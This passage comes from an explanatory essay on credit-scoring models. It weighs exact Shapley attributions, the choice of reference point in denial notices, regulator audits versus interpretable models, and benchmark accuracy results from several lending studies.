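The formula for x₂ has the same form. For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with a declined applicant at (2, 3) and a reference at (0, 1). The applicant scores 11 and the reference scores 1, so there are 10 points to explain. The score is 3 at (0, 3) and 5 at (2, 1). Starting from the applicant, changing x₁ to its reference value first lowers the score by 8, and then changing x₂ lowers it by 2. If x₂ changes first, it accounts for 6 points and x₁ for the other 4. Averaging over the two orders attributes 6 points to x₁ and 4 to x₂.

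If the reference is instead (0, 3), which scores 3, it has the same x₂ as the applicant, so x₁ receives all 8 points of the difference and x₂ receives none. The applicant now gets one reason instead of two, even though the model and the applicant are unchanged and both calculations are exact.

With more inputs, the method averages over more orders. A general model with K inputs needs 2ᴷ evaluations, or 1,024 for ten inputs. Nair and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about 20 inputs.

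They demonstrated the method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs. They trained an unconstrained neural network and a monotone one, in which each of six inputs could move the predicted risk in only one direction. The monotone network had a test AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 for the unconstrained one. The constraint did not visibly hurt performance, though the comparison comes from one test set of 5,000 simulated customers.

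The lender in the example declines anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%. One applicant has a risk of 29.4%, and the reference used for comparison has a risk of 1.6%. Credit age, the time since the applicant's first credit product, accounts for 59.5% of the difference in log-odds between them, and inquiries in the last 12 months account for 31.2%. The two main reasons in a notice to the applicant would be a short credit history and recent inquiries.

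When inputs are correlated, mixing one person's values with another's can produce a combination unlike anything in the data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Nair and colleagues therefore group closely related inputs and switch each group as a unit. Grouping changes little for the first applicant. The two inquiry measures together receive 36.2%, and credit age stays at 59.4%.

Grouping matters more for a second applicant, whose predicted risk is 85.8%. When the inputs are treated separately, the four largest contributions are accounts past due in the last 12 months (31.3%), the amount past due (28.9%), credit age (26.5%) and accounts past due in the last six months (16.6%). A notice listing all four would give the same reason three times. Grouping reduces them to two reasons, past-due accounts (75.7%) and credit age (30.2%). These shares add up to more than 100% because the applicant's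 balances count slightly in their favour.

### Whether this contradicts his position

Sudjianto's stated objection to post-hoc methods is that they are approximations. Baseline Shapley is post-hoc, but it divides the difference exactly. Nair and colleagues also argue that every credit model should respect known directions of effect, because a model that violates them cannot yield reasonable explanations. They want predictions to change smoothly as well. A decision tree's prediction jumps at each split, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can receive different decisions. Nair and colleagues make the same criticism of boosted trees.

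His position is therefore consistent if he means that no explanation can fix a badly designed model, but harder to defend if he means that lenders should do without post-hoc methods. The monotone network had three hidden layers, and nothing in its design limited it to effects of one or two inputs at a time. Nair and colleagues used a post-hoc method to see what it had learned: partial-dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as an input varies.

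Constraining the model limits the relationships it can contain, and computing the attribution exactly ensures that the contributions add up to the difference between two scores. The choice of reference point determines which difference the lender explains, and neither constraints nor exact arithmetic can determine that choice.

An additive model removes the need to average over orders, but the applicant's reasons still depend on the choice of reference. Without the x₁x₂ term, the model in the example becomes f = x₁ + x₂. The reference at (0, 1) then gives contributions of 2 and 2, while the reference at (0, 3) gives 2 and 0.

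### How much the reference point matters

Sudjianto has since made this point himself. He and Burakov write in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) that an exact allocation "does not establish that the reference policy is appropriate". They applied baseline Shapley to boosted trees, the kind of model the 2022 paper criticized for its jumps, and measured how much the reference matters.

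They simulated credit records with six groups of inputs, such as delinquency and revolving credit (mainly credit cards), and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 of the denials by comparing each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose those 50 at random in one version, and in the other they chose the people whom the model's trees sorted most similarly to the applicant.

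Switching from one version to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could also replace the fitted model with the true risk formula while keeping the same references. That changed the leading reason for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison affected the leading reason far more than errors in the model did.

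One applicant, chosen because the change was especially large, had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a log-odds gap of 1.76, and revolving credit contributed −0.07. (A contribution can exceed the gap because others offset it.) Everyone in the similar group also had past delinquencies, but on average they were using only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, revolving credit became the leading reason at 1.14, and delinquency fell to 0.61.

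Regulation B does not clearly settle which answer the applicant should get. The random group fits the official interpretation's comparison with people who narrowly passed. The similar group is selected from the same people, and a lender would have to argue that it gives "substantially similar" results. That is difficult if the leading reason changes for a third of applicants. But a notice can list up to four reasons, so the two methods may often name the same factors in a different order.

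The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the comparison with the random group, the age of the credit file counted as a reason for the denial, with an attribution of 0.40. The attribution was faithful to the model. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built the simulation so that, among people using much of their credit, those with young files were less risky. A real lender would struggle to justify telling someone with a 24-year record that its length counted against them. Requiring that a longer history never raise the predicted risk would have prevented this, but it would probably have made the model less accurate, because some simulated borrowers with longer histories were in fact riskier.

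## Whether lenders lose accuracy with interpretable models

The mortgage study gave only weak support to Sudjianto's premise that interpretable models lose little accuracy, because a single logistic regression did about as well as the merged network. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) dispute the premise in *Unpacking the Black Box*, arguing that confining lenders to fully transparent models can lead to considerably worse results, and that a regulator can often do better by allowing complex models and auditing them.

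### A regulator who sees only a summary

In their model, a lender builds a prediction model and a regulator with different priorities oversees it. The regulator may care more than the lender about approval gaps between racial groups, or about losses in a recession. She cannot examine the whole prediction model, because it has too many parameters or the lender wants to keep it secret. She sees only a summary, a linear regression of its predictions on a few variables.

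She can restrict the lender to linear models with a few variables, which she can read in full and therefore control. Or she can allow any model and dictate the coefficients of the summary. The lender then follows her instructions on what the summary covers and decides the rest itself.

Restriction costs her whatever a simple formula cannot capture about the model she would like. An audit costs her whatever the summary cannot capture about her disagreement with the lender. Write L for the lender's preferred prediction, R for the regulator's, and x for the variables in the simple model or the summary. Blattner and colleagues prove that the audit serves her better exactly when

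min E[(L − R − x·b)²] < min E[(R − x·b)²]

Each side uses the coefficients b that minimize the average squared gap, and the two sides may use different variables. Restricting the model is therefore inefficient when the disagreement is easier to summarize than the regulator's ideal model. If the two sides agree on each borrower's risk and differ only in the mix of borrowers they care about, the regulator can leave a complex model unrestricted.

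A hypothetical example shows why the choice of summary matters. Suppose the lender and the regulator agree that a past default raises an applicant's risk by 10 points. The lender lowers the risk by 2 points for applicants with a home-equity credit line, while the regulator, thinking of a recession, wants to raise it by 2. Half of the applicants with a past default have such a line, as do half of those without one. The regulator always controls the average prediction.

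- If she restricts the lender to past defaults, the model ignores the credit line, and every prediction is 1 point away from the one she wants.
- If she audits a general summary, it covers past defaults, because they explain most of the variation in predictions. The lender keeps its own treatment of the credit line, and every prediction is 2 points off.
- If she audits the effect of the credit line, every prediction is the one she wants.

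A general-purpose explanation can be worse for a regulator than restricting lenders to interpretable models. The best audit uses the variables that best predict where the regulator and the lender disagree. If the regulator is worried about racial gaps, these are the variables most closely related to group membership, and they may matter little for predicting default.

### The lending study

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on credit bureau files for about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their hypothetical lender trained boosted trees on 518 variables and more than 200,000 borrowers, and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses. Each summary covered five variables, and the simple alternative was a linear regression on five.

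| Model | Approval gap, non-minority minus minority (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | About 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The paper's introduction states that the simple model narrows the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results table the gap falls to 1.0 or 1.8 points, depending on who chooses the model, a reduction of well over half. The audited trees still do better on both measures, but the targeted audit removes more than half of the trees' accuracy advantage over the lender's simple model.

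In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 rejected card applicants and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none would otherwise. The audited trees had a recession error of 0.1555, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model and 0.1778 for unaudited trees.

The paper correctly concludes that the regulator would prefer the audited trees to any simple model, but the table only partly supports the same conclusion for the lender. With the lender's own weights, the audited trees have an average error of 0.131, which is lower than the 0.142 of the simple model the regulator would impose but higher than the 0.123 of the simple model the lender would choose.

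### What the comparison leaves out

The simple model in this study uses straight lines and only 5 of the 518 variables. Sudjianto proposes models with curves, interactions and as many inputs as validators can check. The study therefore doesn't separate the loss of accuracy from making a model readable from the loss caused by discarding most of the data.

Sudjianto could accept the theorem. A richer class of readable models can come closer to the regulator's ideal, which shrinks the right-hand side of the inequality and reduces the loss from restricting lenders to those models. Blattner and colleagues did not test an additive model, which would need an error below 0.1031 and almost no approval gap to beat the targeted audit in the study's data.

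The assumption that the overseer sees only a summary also fits a bank's own validators poorly, because they work inside the bank and can inspect the whole model. But a model with hundreds of deep trees is too large to read, so they would still need a summary of it. This reply depends on the bank having a model that people can read and that is accurate enough to use.

### Rewriting shallow trees as an additive model

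Sudjianto's later work addresses boosted trees, the kind of model in Blattner and colleagues' study. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to rewrite shallow boosted trees exactly as an additive model. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits an applicant can pass through, so each final group in a depth-2 tree depends on at most two inputs.

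The method has three steps. The first, aggregation, treats every final group as a rule, such as "add 0.3 if the score is below 620 and the loan exceeds 80% of the house's value". Rules that use only one input add up to a curve for that input, and rules that use the same two inputs add up to a table.

The second step, purification, separates single-input effects from joint ones, as marginal clarity does in GAMI-Net. A single depth-2 tree could contain all four of the invented mortgage lender's risks. Aggregation would then assign them all to score and loan jointly, leaving the separate effects empty. Purification moves the row and column averages from the table to the separate effects. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the 15% again becomes 7 + 3.5 + 3 + 1.5.

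Purifying a model's interaction effects leaves its predictions the same but can greatly change their interpretation. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) reports large changes for boosted trees of depth 2, and shows that the result depends on which distribution of borrowers the analyst uses for the averages. Two validators who use different distributions could therefore draw different curves from the same model.

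The third step, attribution, gives each input its own effect plus half of every two-input effect it takes part in. For the applicant at 15%, the score receives 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25 points and the loan 3.75, which together make up the 8 points between the average of 7% and the applicant's 15%. These are exact Shapley values. They differ from the earlier 7 and 6 because the comparison is now with the average applicant instead of one with neither problem. (In a real default model, the same arithmetic applies to log-odds.)

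Yang and colleagues describe their algorithm as a post-hoc tool that involves no approximation, so, like Aletheia, it is not subject to Sudjianto's objection.

### Accuracy at different depths

Yang and colleagues trained XGBoost at five depths on several datasets, including 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients and a simulated set of credit decisions. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

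| Maximum depth | Taiwan credit, test AUC | Simulated credit, test AUC | Bike rentals, test error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.754 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.395 |

On both credit datasets, allowing effects that involve more than two inputs improved the score by at most 0.002, while the Taiwan results varied by about 0.006 from one repetition to the next. These effects mattered more on the bike data, where the depth-2 model's error was about 5% higher than the depth-5 model's, and the depth-1 model's was 68% higher.

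A depth-2 model can still be too big to read. The Taiwan model had 18 single-input effects and 97 two-input effects. Yang and colleagues required the effects to run in sensible directions, limited the number of steps in each curve and removed the least useful effects. This left 15 curves and 24 heat maps, with an AUC of about 0.772. Accuracy barely fell, but a validator still has 39 plots to check. The model also had only 18 inputs, against more than 500 in Blattner and colleagues' study.

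In *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024), Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues used depth-1 trees to address the fairness problem. Their method uses the trees to divide each input into ranges, merges ranges so that they still predict the outcome but reveal less about an applicant's race, and fits a logistic regression to the result.

On simulated credit data, the plain model had a test AUC of 0.818, and requiring each variable's effect to go in a sensible direction raised it to 0.830. Both versions had an adverse impact ratio (the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's) of about 0.6, below the minimum of 0.8 that Pangia and colleagues wanted. Raising the ratio to 0.85 lowered the AUC to 0.788.

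The paper doesn't compare these models with a deeper one, so this drop reflects the accuracy lost to fairness, not to interpretability. The paper supports part of Blattner and colleagues' argument, because a regulator could read every curve in the first two models and still find a large gap in approvals. Someone has to address the gap directly, by constraining the model or auditing it.

### Evidence from other researchers

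Sudjianto's co-authors ran these tests on their own methods. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) provides an outside check using loans from Lending Club, a former peer-to-peer lending platform. The researchers trained models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones, which is closer to how a bank uses a model than a random split is.

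Schwartz and colleagues used an explainable boosting machine (EBM) as their transparent model. An EBM is an additive model that learns a curve for each input from many small trees. With all the inputs, it had an AUC of 0.674, against 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. They then used SHAP to rank the inputs in the XGBoost model and trained an EBM on only the top ten. This smaller EBM performed about as well as XGBoost with all the inputs.

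Lenders can therefore combine post-hoc explanation with interpretable models. Using SHAP to choose a model's inputs is also less risky than using it in a denial notice. If SHAP picks a poor input, the final model loses some accuracy, which the lender can measure, but no applicant receives a false reason.

The study is weaker evidence of how well a black box could perform at its best, because Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their initial models extensively. One of the EBM's interactions also made little financial sense, because it implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans, though the separate curves for income and loan size looked reasonable. Adding as many as nine interactions improved the model's performance by no more than 0.4%, so a lender could leave them out.

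Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that such problems are common, and that the two-input effects in EBMs are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricts each of these effects to a simple smooth shape and reports accuracy close to that of less constrained models on six datasets. This gives Sudjianto's case some support, but it also suggests that limiting effects to two inputs is not enough to make a model readable.

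*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of published comparisons, found that neural networks used to have an advantage over generalised additive models on larger datasets with more inputs, but the gap has narrowed. In recent years, neither the size of the dataset nor the complexity of the network reliably explained which type of model did better.

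### Stronger black boxes

XGBoost may be too weak a benchmark. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods, including pretrained tabular models, on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Pretrained tabular models learn from huge numbers of mostly artificial tables before they see any of the lender's data. The lender then supplies its past loans and the new applicants, and the model makes predictions without further training.

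| Model | Average test AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 0.764 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets. Its advantage was larger when data were scarce. With 750 records, its AUC was 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. Its performance also declined less when the researchers removed most of the defaults from the data.

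These results weaken the evidence from studies that use XGBoost as their black box, since an additive model that matches XGBoost could still perform worse than CatBoost or TabPFN-3. But Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM, a GAMI-Net or shallow boosted trees, so the results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. Logistic regression trails TabPFN-3 by 0.049, and the study does not show how much of that gap a constrained model would close.

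### What a small difference in AUC is worth

An increase of 0.01 in AUC means one more correct ranking per 100 pairs of defaulter and non-defaulter. In one of their statistical tests, Baesens and colleagues treat two models as practically equivalent if their AUCs differ by no more than 0.01. That test gives a 43% probability that TabPFN-3 and CatBoost are practically equivalent and a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better.

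The threshold is a convention, and a difference of 0.01 in AUC can still matter to a large lender. Suppose a lender has 125,000 applicants, 5% of whom would default, and approves the 100,000 who look safest. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.75 approves about 3,000 people who will default. Raising the AUC to 0.76 avoids roughly 100 of those defaults. If the lender loses $10,000 on each default, that saves about $1 million, which it can weigh against the cost of validating and explaining a black box. A difference of 0.002, like those between depths 2 and 3 on the Taiwan data, would avoid about 20 defaults.

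On the same assumptions, moving from logistic regression to TabPFN-3 would avoid about 500 defaults, and an additive model could provide part of that gain. Better predictions can also reduce the capital a bank must hold against losses. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate by Alonso and Carbo that machine learning could lower this capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%.

AUC measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, not whether its predicted risks are too low overall. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. The underestimate matters more for setting aside money against losses than for deciding whom to approve, and a bank can correct it with a separate adjustment.

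Relying on test scores also means assuming that future borrowers will resemble past ones. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested an additive model with interactions on a large collection of tabular datasets, where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. They then compared it with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree model, on test data that differed systematically from the training data, and reported that the additive structure was an advantage. The datasets were not specific to lending, but lenders face the same kind of change when a recession begins.
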